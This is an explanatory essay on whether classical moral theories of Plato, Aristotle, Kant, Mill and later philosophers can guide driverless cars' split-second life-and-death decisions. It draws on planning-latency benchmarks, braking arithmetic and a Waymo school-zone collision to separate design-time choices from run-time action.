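# Whether philosophers' theories of ethics apply to split-second machine decisions about life and death

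## What are the theories, and what is a split-second machine decision?

Moral philosophy is the study of what people ought to do and why. For most of its history, the agents it dealt with were human. Engineers now build machines, such as driverless cars, aircraft systems, robots and weapons, that act on their own where someone can get hurt. These machines choose a movement in a fraction of a second. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether the old theories can guide these machines.

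The historian Yuval Noah Harari described one version of the dispute to an audience at Google in 2018, in a conversation released on the company's podcast, Talks at Google. He imagined a self-driving car whose owner is asleep in the back seat. Two children chase a ball into its path, and the car can spare them only by swerving off a cliff and killing the owner. Harari said philosophers have argued about this sort of question for thousands of years "with very little impact on human life", because even if Kant, Schopenhauer and Mill had agreed on an answer, a person in a crisis would still react from the gut. But engineers are impatient to have the car on the road next year, he said, and it will do whatever they program it to do. Harari called this "a mathematical guarantee" and concluded that people now have to think much harder about the right answer.

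This argument is closer to a defense of philosophy than a dismissal of it. According to Harari, ethical theories failed to matter because they had no influence on human reflexes, and software removes that obstacle. For his argument to work, a theory has to give a definite answer to a case like his, and an engineer has to be able to write that answer as an instruction that the car then carries out.

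### Five theories and a runaway trolley

Plato held that just acts are imperfect copies of the Form of Justice, an unchanging standard that people can grasp only through thought. There are other Forms, the highest of which is the Good. Someone who knows the Form of Justice can judge which acts measure up to it. Plato left no list of permitted acts and no formula for producing one, so a programmer who wanted to use his theory would first have to find someone with that knowledge.

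Immanuel Kant, in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* of 1785, offered something that looks more like a procedure. Every deliberate act has a maxim, the principle the agent acts on, which states the act, the circumstances and the purpose. Under Kant's universal-law test, people may act on a maxim only if they can also will that everyone act on it. His best-known example is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. If everybody in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises and his plan would fail, so he may not do it. Kant also forbade using a person as a mere means, only as a tool for someone else's purpose. The borrower uses the lender this way, because the lender cannot agree to a plan that the borrower hides from him.

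Utilitarians, most famously Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, judge an act by its results. They hold that the right act is the one that leaves the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. This is the act $a$ with the largest $\sum_i u_i(a)$, where $u_i(a)$ is the well-being of person $i$ after act $a$. Who did what to whom matters only to the extent that it changes this total.

Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle and begins with the agent's character. Roughly, the right act is what a person of good character would do in the circumstances. Good character consists of settled dispositions, such as courage and justice, and the practical wisdom to see what a situation calls for. People acquire it by practice, much as they learn an instrument. Aristotle did not think anyone could reduce ethics to exact rules.

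Contract theorists hold that a principle is right if people would agree to it under fair conditions. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would turn out to be. He argued that they would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. Suppose one option leaves two people at 10 and 1 on some scale of well-being, and another leaves them at 5 and 4. A utilitarian would choose the first because its total is higher, 11 rather than 9, while someone following maximin would choose the second because its worst-off person has 4 rather than 1. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so applying maximin to a swerving car extends it to a case he did not discuss.

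Philosophers usually contrast these theories using the trolley problem. Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967, in an article about abortion, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave it its name and many of its variants. A runaway trolley will kill five people on the track unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say that diverting it is permissible. In one of Thomson's variants, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people say that this is wrong, though it would also kill one person to save five. A utilitarian who considers only the number of deaths has to treat the two cases alike. A Kantian can try to distinguish them by arguing that pushing the man uses him as a tool to stop the trolley, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. Philosophers still disagree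 about which principle, if any, explains both judgments.

Harari's cliff is a trolley case in which the one person is the vehicle's owner. Like the original, it has two options, each with an outcome that is certain. People dispute whether such cases occur on real roads, but a car's computer doesn't receive its situations as two options with certain outcomes.

### What the machine does

A driverless car repeats the same cycle many times a second, whether or not anything is wrong. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings, and software uses the recordings to identify objects and their positions and speeds. The software predicts where those objects will go, then generates candidate trajectories, which are planned paths with speeds for the next few seconds. It scores the trajectories, and the car starts to follow the one with the best score.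 The car discards the rest of that plan once newer sensor readings arrive and the cycle begins again.

The scoring step is where a moral theory would have to go in, if it goes in anywhere. Engineers usually score with a cost function, a formula that gives each candidate a number so that the machine can pick the lowest. A toy version might be

$$\text{cost} = 1000 \times \text{(probability of a collision)} + 1 \times \text{(seconds of delay)}.$$

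With these weights, a manoeuvre that saves two seconds and adds one chance in a thousand of a collision gets the lower cost, and the car takes it. An engineer who finds that unacceptable can raise the weight on collisions, but a large enough saving of time will still outweigh the added risk. The alternative is a constraint, a condition that an action must satisfy whatever its benefits. The software discards any candidate that breaks it. The cost function resembles utilitarianism and the constraint resembles Kantian ethics, but only in form. Seconds of delay are not human well-being, and an engineer can impose a constraint on braking force for reasons unrelated to respect for persons.

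Waymo's deployed robotaxis have both parts, according to the company's own accounts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a later stage that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer that verifies the output. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a "hard backstop", which makes it a constraint in the sense above. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Such a network need not produce a list of candidates for an outsider to inspect.

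How long one cycle takes depends on what the system has to compute. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two networks. A large network that models how the whole scene will develop needs 0.94 seconds for each update, so it runs in the background on its own processor. A small, fast network combines the latest finished update with live camera images and plans a trajectory every tenth of a second, with a delay of about 110 milliseconds. In another configuration, the system generates several candidate trajectories, predicts six driving sub-scores for each and combines five of them to choose one, which raises the delay to 198 milliseconds. Comparing alternatives takes time even when the comparison has no moral content. The system in *Beyond Planning* (2026) has a tighter limit of 50 milliseconds per cycle, of which perception takes about 16.

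These figures come from research benchmarks. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program, and found it much slower. It took 522 milliseconds on average to get from perception to decision, and more than a second in the slowest one per cent of cycles. These times don't include the brakes' response. Waymo's cars may well be faster. In *A look under our trunk* (2026), Waymo says they make decisions "within milliseconds" but gives no number.

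Explicit reasoning is slower still. The driving model in *FactorDrive* (2026) works step by step through the factors that matter in a scene before it plans, which is about as close as these systems come to deliberation. It averaged 3.46 seconds per decision on a data-centre processor, though its developers expect compressing the model to reduce this. Waymo calls models that reason in language about images "too slow for real-time control" and uses them to supply hints to the faster system.

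Each distance below is the time multiplied by a car's speed of 50 km/h. The hardware differs from row to row, so the distances show orders of magnitude and can't be used to rank the rows.

| Source | What it timed | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Planning* | budget for one cycle | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| Wang and colleagues | one decision | 0.11 s | 1.5 m |
| Wang and colleagues | one decision with scored candidates | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
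| He and Shi | perception to decision, average | 0.52 s | 7.2 m |
| He and Shi | perception to decision, slowest 1% | over 1.04 s | over 14.4 m |
| *FactorDrive* | one decision with step-by-step reasoning | 3.46 s | 48 m |

All of this happens at run time, when the machine selects an action. Design time is the months or years before, when people choose its rules, its training and the penalties it assigns to outcomes. They have much longer than milliseconds to decide and could consult a philosopher. At run time, the machine has to rely on what they built into it.

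The distinction also casts doubt on Harari's "mathematical guarantee". He imagines an engineer writing a line of code that sends the car off the cliff if it would otherwise hit two children. Waymo describes a less direct process. Its engineers train a large model in simulation, using rewards and penalties, and then train smaller models to imitate it because the large one is too big to run in a car. The engineers choose the penalties, but they have to test how the small model will behave on an unfamiliar road because they can't work that out from the program. A hard constraint comes closer to a guarantee, but it still depends on what the sensors report, so a car that mistakes a child for a plastic bag could hit the child without breaking its rule about children.

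### The arithmetic of braking

Take a car at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 metres per second, and a child who steps out 20 metres ahead. Assume that the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, a hard stop on a dry road. A car with speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and deceleration $b$ stops in

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The first term is the distance covered before braking begins. The second is the braking distance, which is about 12 metres for both the driver and the machine. A driver who reacts in 1 second travels 13.9 metres before braking and needs about 26 metres in all to stop. Only about 20 are available, so the car hits the child at about 35 km/h. A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds travels 2.8 metres before braking and stops after about 15, roughly 5 metres short of the child.

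No one consulted a moral theory here, and it is hard to see what one would have added, since a Kantian, a utilitarian and an admirer of Aristotle would all want the car to stop. The outcome depends on whether the car reacts within 0.57 seconds. If it takes longer, it hits the child. With the average cycle that He and Shi measured, 522 milliseconds, the car would stop in a little over 19 metres, provided the brakes respond almost at once. With one of their slowest cycles, it would do no better than the human driver. About 369 of the 522 milliseconds went on passing data between programs inside the vehicle, and He and Shi estimate that a better method, using shared memory, would cut the average cycle to 290. In this example, that would shorten the stopping distance by 3 metres.

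Fast reactions shorten the stretch of road on which Harari's question can arise, but they don't eliminate it. If the child is only 10 metres ahead, neither the human nor the machine can stop in time. The human driver hits her at the full 50 km/h, before touching the brake, and the fast machine hits her at about 32 km/h. It then matters whether the car could swerve, and into whom, and an ethical theory might help decide what it should do.

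Initial speed matters more than either. At 30 km/h, even the driver with the one-second reaction stops in about 13 metres. Federal accident investigators at the NTSB have taken up this point. Their preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), reports that on 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody in it struck a 9-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that, by the company's own model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car reacted much faster than that human would have.

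As NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) sets out, the road-safety regulator is instead investigating whether the car had shown appropriate caution in the first place, given that children were arriving at a school within two blocks, with a crossing guard and double-parked cars in the street. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that the accident investigators' separate inquiry was still open in March. How slowly a car should pass a school at half past eight in the morning is partly a moral question, because any answer trades passengers' time against children's safety, and the car's designers have months to answer it.

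## Did Plato, Aristotle, Kant and Mill consider decisions made in haste?

People who complain that the classical philosophers had no deadline may mean that nobody hurried them while they worked out their theories, or that only someone with unlimited time could apply those theories. The first is true, but a theory that took a long time to develop may still be quick to apply. Mathematicians needed centuries to arrive at methods of arithmetic that a child now uses in seconds, and a theory of ethics might be like that. The second complaint is more serious because, if it is right, the theories are useless to a car that has half a second to decide.

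Kant gives an example of the first kind of leisure in a footnote to *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. He recalls a letter from the philosopher Johann Georg Sulzer, who asked why moral teaching has so little effect on people. Kant wanted his answer to be complete, and by his own account it "came too late". Sulzer died in 1779, six years before the book appeared. The time Kant took to write has no bearing on how long anyone needs to apply what he wrote.

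Plato, Aristotle, Kant and Mill all discussed people who have to act before they can think everything through, including ships' captains, soldiers in sudden danger, a man who needs money at once and sailors who can't stop to do astronomy. None of them imagined an agent that acts in a tenth of a second, so what they would have thought of one is partly guesswork.

### Plato's captain and the written rule

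Plato asked for more preparation than any of the others. The future rulers in his *Republic* study mathematics in their twenties, spend five years on philosophical argument and then hold lesser offices for fifteen. The best of them see the Good and start to govern by it only at fifty. Plato doesn't claim that such a ruler would then be slow to decide. The decades of training prepare the ruler to judge, and the equivalent preparation for a machine would take place during its design.

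Plato also recognized that a time limit can affect a verdict. In his *Apology*, Socrates tells the jury that has just convicted him that other cities spend several days on a trial for a person's life, whereas Athens allows one. He says he would have persuaded them if he had had more time. A self-driving car with a child in front of it can't be given more time to decide.

Plato came closest to the machine's predicament in *Statesman*, a dialogue about government. A visitor from the city of Elea argues that laws are always makeshift. People and their actions differ and nothing in human life stands still, so no science could produce a simple rule that holds for everyone at all times. In Harold North Fowler's 1925 English translation, the visitor compares law to "a stubborn and ignorant man" who lets nobody depart from his orders or even question them, even when someone has since thought of something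 better.

The visitor says laws are still needed because expertise is scarce. Athletic trainers can't prescribe exercise for each body when they have a whole class to look after, so they make everyone start and stop together. Similarly, no ruler could sit beside each citizen for life and tell him what to do at every turn, and one who could would hardly bother to write laws. A car's computer is with its passengers for the whole journey and processes each situation as it arises. The visitor's practical reason for having rules therefore doesn't apply to it, although it lacks the ruler's knowledge.

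The visitor also imagines a physician who leaves written orders for his patients while he is away. If he returns early and finds that the weather has changed, he will change the treatment, and everyone would laugh at him if he felt bound by his own note. Engineers who have released a vehicle are in a similar position. They can revise the software when they learn of a problem, but they can't intervene in the half-second when the old instruction turns out to be wrong.

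Plato's visitor describes a ship's captain who needs no written instructions. The captain watches for whatever is good for the ship and its crew at each moment, and makes his knowledge his law. The visitor contrasts him with a city that distrusts captains and doctors. Its citizens hold an assembly where anyone may offer an opinion on navigation, and they carve the majority's view on tablets. They pick captains by lot, prosecute those who depart from the tablets, and forbid research into sailing that contradicts them. The visitor's young listener replies that such laws would ruin every art. The same objection would apply to an engineer who set a car's priorities by opinion poll and never revised them.

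Yet the visitor thinks it would be even worse if a captain chosen by lot, who knows nothing about sailing, ignored the written rules for money or to do someone a favour. Laws at least hold the results of long experience and careful discussion, so where nobody has the true ruler's knowledge, the next best course is to forbid any breach of them. A ruler who sets the law aside claiming to know what is best, but really acts from desire and ignorance, is a tyrant.

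This implies that a machine with rules but no knowledge of the good should not break a rule because it calculates that doing so would be better in a particular case. Suppose the rule is never to cross the solid line in the middle of the road. A child runs out, and the oncoming lane looks empty. The car may cross only if people who understand the matter have already written an exception, such as one that lets it cross to avoid a person when its sensors show the other lane clear for 100 metres. Without the exception, it brakes, stays in its lane and perhaps hits the child. Plato acknowledges this drawback, since his visitor calls strict obedience to law right only as a second choice.

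Someone could object that a car isn't ignorant, since it measures its speed and stopping distance better than any lawmaker could. In that field it resembles the captain, and I think this is a good argument for letting it decide how to brake.

 

But the captain can know how to steer without knowing whose life to put at risk. In another dialogue, the *Gorgias*, Plato has Socrates remark that a pilot who brings his passengers safely into port can't tell which of them he has benefited by not letting them drown.

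The visitor recommends obeying written law because people have tested it for a long time and argued over its details. Driverless cars have carried the public for only a few years, so his argument gives less reason to obey the rules written for them.

### Aristotle on sudden danger

Aristotle includes haste in his definition of courage in *The Nicomachean Ethics*. The courageous person in the strict sense is fearless in the face of an honourable death and of sudden emergencies that involve death, which mostly occur in war. Two chapters later, Aristotle explains that a soldier's calm is better proof of courage when danger surprises him than when he sees it coming. A soldier who foresees danger can reason that he ought to stand firm, but one who is surprised has no time to reason and acts from his settled character.

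By the same reasoning, we learn less about a car when it does well in a test its engineers prepared it for than when it copes with a situation they never thought of.

Aristotle thought deliberation was slow, so he had a reason to want something else for emergencies. Elsewhere in the same work he cites a saying that people should deliberate slowly and then act fast. He also held that general rules don't settle particular cases, so agents have to judge what suits the occasion, as physicians and navigators do. A soldier in an ambush can't deliberate, and he can't get enough guidance from a rule, so he has to rely on a trained way of seeing and responding.

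It isn't clear that someone who acts this way has made a choice. The second half of Aristotle's Greek sentence about sudden danger has no verb, so translators have to supply one. The version headed *Of courage improperly so called* has "we must choose according to our character", while another has only that sudden actions must accord with it. The second translation fits better with an earlier chapter, where Aristotle calls acts done on the spur of the moment voluntary but not chosen. On that reading his position is awkward, because he treats choice as central to virtue, yet the best proof of courage is an act that the brave man didn't choose.

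Aristotle can still credit the soldier for standing firm, because he holds people responsible for the characters they have formed through practice, and the soldier formed his through years of earlier choices. A car has made no such choices. Engineers formed its responses, so if responsibility belongs to whoever formed the character, the engineers are responsible for what they chose when they designed the car.

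Aristotle also warns about relying on experience. Professional soldiers look brave because they have lived through many false alarms and handle their weapons well. But when the danger grows too great and they are outnumbered, they are the first to run, while citizen troops stay and die, as happened at the temple of Hermes. He explains that the professionals fear death more than disgrace, which has no counterpart in a machine. He adds that they faced the danger in the first place only because they thought they were stronger, and this point applies to machines too. A network trained on millions of ordinary journeys may be steady as long as conditions on the road resemble those journeys, but its record on them doesn't show how it will behave when conditions change.

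Aristotle can answer the objection about time, but engineers would find his answer hard to apply. His standard is the person of practical wisdom, and an engineer with no such person to consult can't work out from the *Ethics* how a car should respond to a skidding lorry. Even a car that always responded correctly would not be courageous by his standards, since the brave person acts because it is noble to do so.

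### Is Kant's test quick, or only simple?

Kant describes a borrower who is thinking of making a false promise. To judge whether the promise is prudent, the borrower has to guess what will happen once people find out and whether losing their trust will hurt him more than the money would help. He can judge whether it is consistent with duty by applying the universal-law test, which Kant calls the "shortest and least deceptive way" to an answer. He soon sees that his plan fails the test, and he doesn't need to be shrewd or know how the world works to see it. Kant compares the principle to a compass that guides ordinary people in every case they face.

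That makes the test simple in that it requires little information, but a simple test can still be slow. Anyone can understand how to check whether a number is prime by dividing it by every smaller number above 1, but nobody could finish doing this by hand for a thirty-digit number in a lifetime. When Kant calls his way the shortest, he means only that it is faster than forecasting consequences.

Kant also seems to have held the stronger view that ordinary people can judge a case on the spot, with no elaborate method. Ramsauer (2026), in *Kant's Casuistical Questions*, points to several passages in which they do. In one, from an essay of 1793, a man is holding money for an owner who has died. The heirs know nothing about it, and the man's own family is destitute. Kant thinks that even a child of eight or nine would see that he must give the money to the heirs.

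Kant even gives a reason to distrust slow deliberation. People want to be happy and duty gets in the way, so they look for arguments that make duty fit their wishes. He calls this tendency a natural dialectic. He adds that a philosopher has no better principle than anyone else and is easily confused by irrelevant considerations. Extra time can therefore do harm when a person is tempted. A car isn't tempted, but the people who build it may be if a strict speed limit near schools would make their service slower than a competitor's, and they have months to talk themselves out of the limit.

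The borrower gets his answer quickly in part because he knows how lenders behave. Someone who had never seen a person keep or break a promise couldn't work out that promises would end if everyone lied. Kant could take this knowledge for granted because every adult has it, but a car's computer has it only if somebody has supplied it.

Kant's borrower also knows what he intends, and this is harder to reproduce. If a car can miss a child only by swerving towards a cyclist, its maxim might be to swerve whenever this saves a child, to endanger a bystander in order to rescue someone already in danger, or to keep the number of injuries as low as possible. All three describe the same turn of the wheel, but they may not all pass the universal-law test. The borrower doesn't have to choose a description because he already has a plan, but somebody has to choose one for the car. Computer scientists who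 write formal versions of the test face the same choice.

Kant says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in a passage that Ramsauer quotes, that deciding how a maxim applies to a particular case takes judgment. Judgment provides a further, subordinate maxim, and one can always ask for another principle for applying that one. A program that had to find a principle for applying each of its principles would never finish. Kant confines this problem to imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, which leave open how much to do and when. Strict, or "perfect", duties leave no such latitude, so a machine that only had to obey prohibitions might escape the regress, though it would still have to recognise what counts as a breach.

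The same book contains eight sets of "casuistical questions", six of them about perfect duties. Several are about life and death. Kant asks whether Curtius, the legendary Roman who rode into a chasm to save his city, murdered himself. He asks whether a king may carry poison into battle so that, if captured, he can't be forced to agree to a ransom that harms his state. He also asks whether a man bitten by a mad dog did wrong when he felt the disease coming on and killed himself to avoid hurting anyone in his madness. This last case is quite close to Harari's car, except that the man gives up his own life, while the car's sleeping owner has no say. Kant doesn't answer these questions where he raises them.

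Kant also asks about smallpox inoculation, which in his day usually meant infecting a healthy person with pus from a sick one in the hope of causing a mild case. He says the patient risks his life to preserve it, and thinks the patient's position is more doubtful than a sailor's, because the sailor doesn't cause the storm. A German doctor in charge of inoculations wrote to Kant in 1799 and 1800 to ask whether the practice was permissible. Kant drafted an answer but never finished it. In his notes, as Ramsauer reads them, he leaned towards no, because he thought a better chance of surviving smallpox couldn't outweigh the duty not to risk one's life.

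Scholars disagree about the purpose of Kant's casuistical questions. In *Kant casuistry and casuistical questions*, Schuessler (2021) argues that the questions about perfect duties are not casuistry in Kant's sense. According to Ramsauer, Schuessler regards them as classroom exercises that test whether pupils have understood a duty. If so, the questions have answers, and a good pupil could presumably give them quickly. Ramsauer objects that senior Kant scholars keep failing the exercise. Ramsauer thinks Kant wanted to show people the kinds of moral difficulty they face, including their skill at finding excuses, and that anyone who hopes to settle such difficulties with an algorithm has misunderstood them.

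Ramsauer also finds that Kant answered at least three of the five questions about suicide in other writings, so he didn't consider them all open. Still, Ramsauer's objection to Schuessler seems right for inoculation. Kant had years to think about inoculation, and scholars still argue about what sort of question it is. The difficulty is deciding whether the patient is gambling with his life or protecting it, and faster processing wouldn't make that easier.

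### Mill's almanac

Of the four, only Mill directly answers the objection, which utilitarians often heard, that there is no time before acting to calculate how an action will affect the general happiness. In *Utilitarianism*, published as a book in 1863, he replies that one might as well call Christianity useless as a guide because nobody can read through both Testaments before every act. He adds that there has been "the whole past duration of the human species" in which to learn what tends to follow from murder or theft. People pass on what they have learned as ordinary moral rules, which Mill calls secondary principles, so no one has to work out again whether murder is harmful.

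Mill then points out that nobody denies navigation is based on astronomy just because sailors have no time to calculate the Nautical Almanack at sea. They take it with them already calculated. The almanac was a book of tables that gave the positions of the sun, moon and stars in advance. A sailor measured an angle in the sky, looked up the entry and worked out where he was with some arithmetic. Unlike Plato's captain, who carries his knowledge in his head and needs no written rules, Mill's sailor can get home knowing very little astronomy.

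As a reply to the objection, this seems to me decisive against anyone who thinks that utilitarians must calculate at the moment of acting.

It also matches how engineers work, since they do most of their calculating at design time and leave the car to apply the results. Situations that those calculations don't cover are harder to deal with.

Astronomers can fill in the nautical almanac in advance because sailors don't affect the movements of the stars. But pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop for them may step out more freely, and then the rule that was safest when the engineers calculated it may no longer be the safest. Astronomers can also provide an entry for every night of the coming year, whereas nobody can list every situation a car will meet.

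Mill says people need to appeal to the first principle, happiness, only when secondary principles conflict. In Harari's cliff example they do conflict, because the car can't both spare the children and protect its passenger. Mill therefore seems to require the full calculation in the case where there is least time for it.

A defender can reply that Mill allows exceptions to the rule of truthfulness, such as keeping bad news from someone who is dangerously ill, and wants people to recognise them and, if possible, define their limits. Engineers could likewise weigh conflicting rules against each other beforehand and add the results to the tables. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, which a team could work through, but there would be far more work if the right answer for each pair depends on speeds, distances and the number of people in the way.

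Rules can also fail when people do something new. When the physician Zabdiel Boylston began inoculating people against smallpox in Boston in 1721, he seemed to be breaking the ordinary moral rule against giving healthy people a deadly disease. About 2 per cent of his patients died. Of the residents who caught smallpox in the usual way, about 14 per cent died, and a little over half the town caught it, so a resident who did nothing had a roughly 8 per cent risk of dying. Leaving aside anyone his patients infected, the old rule was wrong here. Mill can accept this, because he insists that secondary principles can always be improved. But people improved this one by breaking it and counting the deaths, and the first patients had no earlier results to guide them.

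Driverless cars are new in the same way. People have learned about emergencies on the road from drivers who take about a second to react and easily lose control when they wrench the wheel. Advice to brake in a straight line rather than swerve may suit those drivers but not a machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds. Driverless cars also have little experience of deadly emergencies. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on their own, but American traffic as a whole produces only a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had two or three deaths over the same distance, far too few to teach anyone whom a car should endanger.

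Mill could also reply that people can have a rule for situations that no other rule covers. A sailor off an uncharted coast slows down and measures the depth, and he knows to do this because sailors have met other uncharted coasts. For a car, the rule would be to slow down whenever its software can't identify what is ahead. The rule fails when the unfamiliar thing appears too late for slowing down to help. It is also of little use to an aircraft, which has to keep flying while its crew or computers work out what is wrong.

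## Must a moral theory be usable in the last second?

An ethical theory may be impossible to apply in a hurry, just as the sailors in Mill's example couldn't calculate their almanac at sea. Whether this counts against the theory depends on its purpose. It might be meant to state what makes acts right or to give people a method for choosing acts, and it could succeed at one and fail at the other.

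In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) defended utilitarianism against critics who pointed to the practical difficulties people have applying it to concrete situations. Bales replied that these critics had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Philosophers now usually call the first a criterion of rightness and the second a decision procedure.

Chess has both a criterion for winning moves and advice for finding them. A move wins if it leads to checkmate whatever the opponent replies. In most positions no player can apply this criterion, because there are far too many replies to follow, so players rely on advice such as protecting the king and controlling the centre of the board. Players who follow this advice tend to find winning moves, so the criterion explains why the advice is good even though nobody consults the criterion during a game.

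For a car in an emergency, a utilitarian criterion might be that the right path is the one that does the least total harm. The procedure might be to brake hard and stay in lane unless the next lane is clear. If Bales is right, the car's lack of time to apply the criterion does not refute it. Investigators with a month to reconstruct the crash can apply it, and they may conclude that the car took the wrong path even though it followed the best procedure anyone had.

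In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare used two imaginary figures to suggest where the procedure should come from. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no bias in his own favour, and he thinks fast enough to work out the best act in any situation on the spot. The prole, named after the proles in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, can't think this way at all and relies on simple rules learned from others. Hare thought everyone resembles both to some extent. In his view, people with time to think should reason as much like the archangel as they can and choose the rules that will bring their conduct closest to his. In a crisis, they should normally follow those rules without reconsidering them. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, classes this as indirect utilitarianism, which separates the criterion from the procedure as Bales did.

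The engineers and the car don't quite match Hare's archangel and prole. Engineers have time, but they don't have the archangel's knowledge. A car that compares several paths in 200 milliseconds has something like the archangel's speed, but it also lacks his knowledge, including how each outcome would affect everyone involved. Hare's rules also had to be simple enough for people to learn. A car can store rules much too long for anyone to remember, so the best rules for cars may be more detailed than the best rules for people.

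### Holly Smith on theories that people can't use

Bales's distinction seems to let a theory off very lightly, since it could be useless to everyone and still be true. Holly Smith, in *Making Morality Work* (2018), asked whether that is good enough. In a review that shares the book's title, Graham (2019) sets out her definition of usability. Roughly, a person can use a principle now to decide what to do at some later time if she meets these conditions:

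- The principle prescribes acts because they have a certain feature, such as doing the least harm.
- She believes there is an act she could perform at the later time, and that it would have this feature.
- If she wanted guidance from the principle, these beliefs would lead her to conclude that it prescribes that act.

Smith calls this core usability. Extended usability also requires the agent's beliefs to be true. If a driver swerves left because she believes it will harm nobody, but hits a cyclist she hadn't seen, she has used the principle of least harm only in the core sense.

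Smith's definition separates the time of deciding from the time of acting. Someone can decide in March what to do if there is a fire in June, so a theory that nobody could use during the fire may have been usable in March. Engineers are in a similar position when they design a car, except that the definition has the same person deciding and acting, and here the car carries out what the engineers decided.

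Smith identifies four reasons why people want a moral theory to be usable. Some think usability is part of the concept of morality. Others think it would be unfair if people couldn't live a good life because they couldn't work out what the true theory required. The other two reasons are that a usable theory would make society better off and that it would get people to act more often as the theory prescribes. The argument from fairness doesn't apply to a car, which has no moral life, but the two arguments from results do, since a theory that nobody can turn into working software won't protect anyone on the road.

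One response to the demand for usability is to treat a moral theory as false if people can't use it. The opposite response, which Smith calls austere, is that if people can't use a true theory, "that is a defect in us, not a defect in the theory". Her hybrid response keeps the theory's criterion of right and wrong even if no one can use it, but holds that a complete theory must add a second set of rules that people can use.

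So Smith does not think that an unusable criterion must be false. When people are mistaken about the facts, she accepts the austere response, because no plausible theory could guarantee that they will act rightly. But she thinks this response fails when people are uncertain. Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, describes a mayor who has to make the least damaging cut to her city's budget and doesn't know whether to cut education or public transport. Someone with a false belief about which cut was less damaging could still use the mayor's principle to reach a decision, but the mayor can't, so she needs a further rule.

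In this scheme, a shortage of time causes uncertainty. A driver with an hour to think might work out which path would do the least harm. After one second she hasn't worked it out, so she lacks the belief she needs to apply the principle.

Smith ranks the additional rules, or decision guides. The top guide has the same content as the criterion. The next tells people to choose the act with the highest expected moral value, which means weighting the value of each possible result by its probability. Lower guides require less knowledge, and the last permits any act. People should use the highest guide they can. For a car, the first guide might be to take the path that does the least harm, the second to take the path with the least expected harm according to the sensors, and the third to brake in a straight line. An engineer would probably want the car to start from the bottom, because it could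 run out of time trying higher guides that it couldn't use. The car would brake at once and change course only if it managed to apply a better guide in time.

One of Graham's two objections is that a person may be unsure how to rank the guides. Smith then offers further rules for ranking them, more rules for ranking those, and so on without end. She expects people's uncertainty to run out at some level, but Graham suspects that it grows as the rules become more abstract. This objection is less troubling for a car, because its engineers can fix the ranking in advance and the software follows it. The engineers may still doubt whether the ranking is right.

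Graham also objects that Smith's definition demands too much, because it requires full belief. Suppose someone knows only that pressing a button has a 50 per cent chance of doing more good than leaving it alone, and a 50 per cent chance of having no effect. Smith's definition implies that she can't use the principle of doing the most good, but Graham thinks she obviously can, and should press the button. He therefore favours the austere response to uncertainty as well as to error.

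Graham is right about this button, but it is an easy case, since pressing it can't turn out worse than leaving it alone. If the other 50 per cent were a chance of doing harm, the instruction to do the most good wouldn't be enough for her to decide, and she would need a rule about risk. A car can face both kinds of case. If a child runs out and there is no traffic behind, braking is at least as good as not braking, whatever else the sensors have missed. But swerving may save the child or kill a cyclist, and a criterion about actual results isn't enough to decide whether to swerve.

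Another reviewer, Rosenqvist, suggests in *Holly M. Smith, Making Morality Work* that usability could make a theory better without making it true. Newton's law of gravitation is strictly speaking false, but its usefulness still makes it a good theory to some extent. By the same reasoning, engineers might do better with a moral theory that is slightly wrong but easy to program than with a correct one they can't program.

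In *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, Clarke-Doane (2021) doubts that any moral theory is usable by everyone in the sense that matters most for action. Even a person who knew all the moral facts would still face the question of what to do. That question remains for the people who decide whether to release a car's software, but not for the software, which follows the path with the best score.

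### When does a car decide?

Smith's definition is about agents with beliefs and wants, and it isn't obvious that a car has either. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022), in *Digital Humanism*, deny that a self-driving car is a moral agent. They write that immediately before it crashes "no more decisions can be made", because people made the decision when they settled how to program it. In their view, that process may take a long time and runs from legal regulation through the manufacturer to the individual programmer. They don't think machine learning changes this, since people select the training examples and decide which answers count as correct.

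If they are right, the regulators and engineers are the ones who have to use a moral theory, and they use it before the last second. Nobody is using a theory in the last second itself, so asking whether one is usable then is asking about the wrong moment.

One of their own examples shows that this account leaves out what the machine has to work out on the spot. In the film *I, Robot*, two cars sink into a river, and a robot rescues a detective, Spooner, rather than a girl, Sarah, because it calculates that he has a 45 per cent chance of survival and she has an 11 per cent chance. Its makers may have decided that it should save whoever was likelier to live, but they can't have decided that it should save Spooner, since they didn't know he would be in the river. The robot had to estimate the percentages there, and it would have saved Sarah if its estimates had been reversed.

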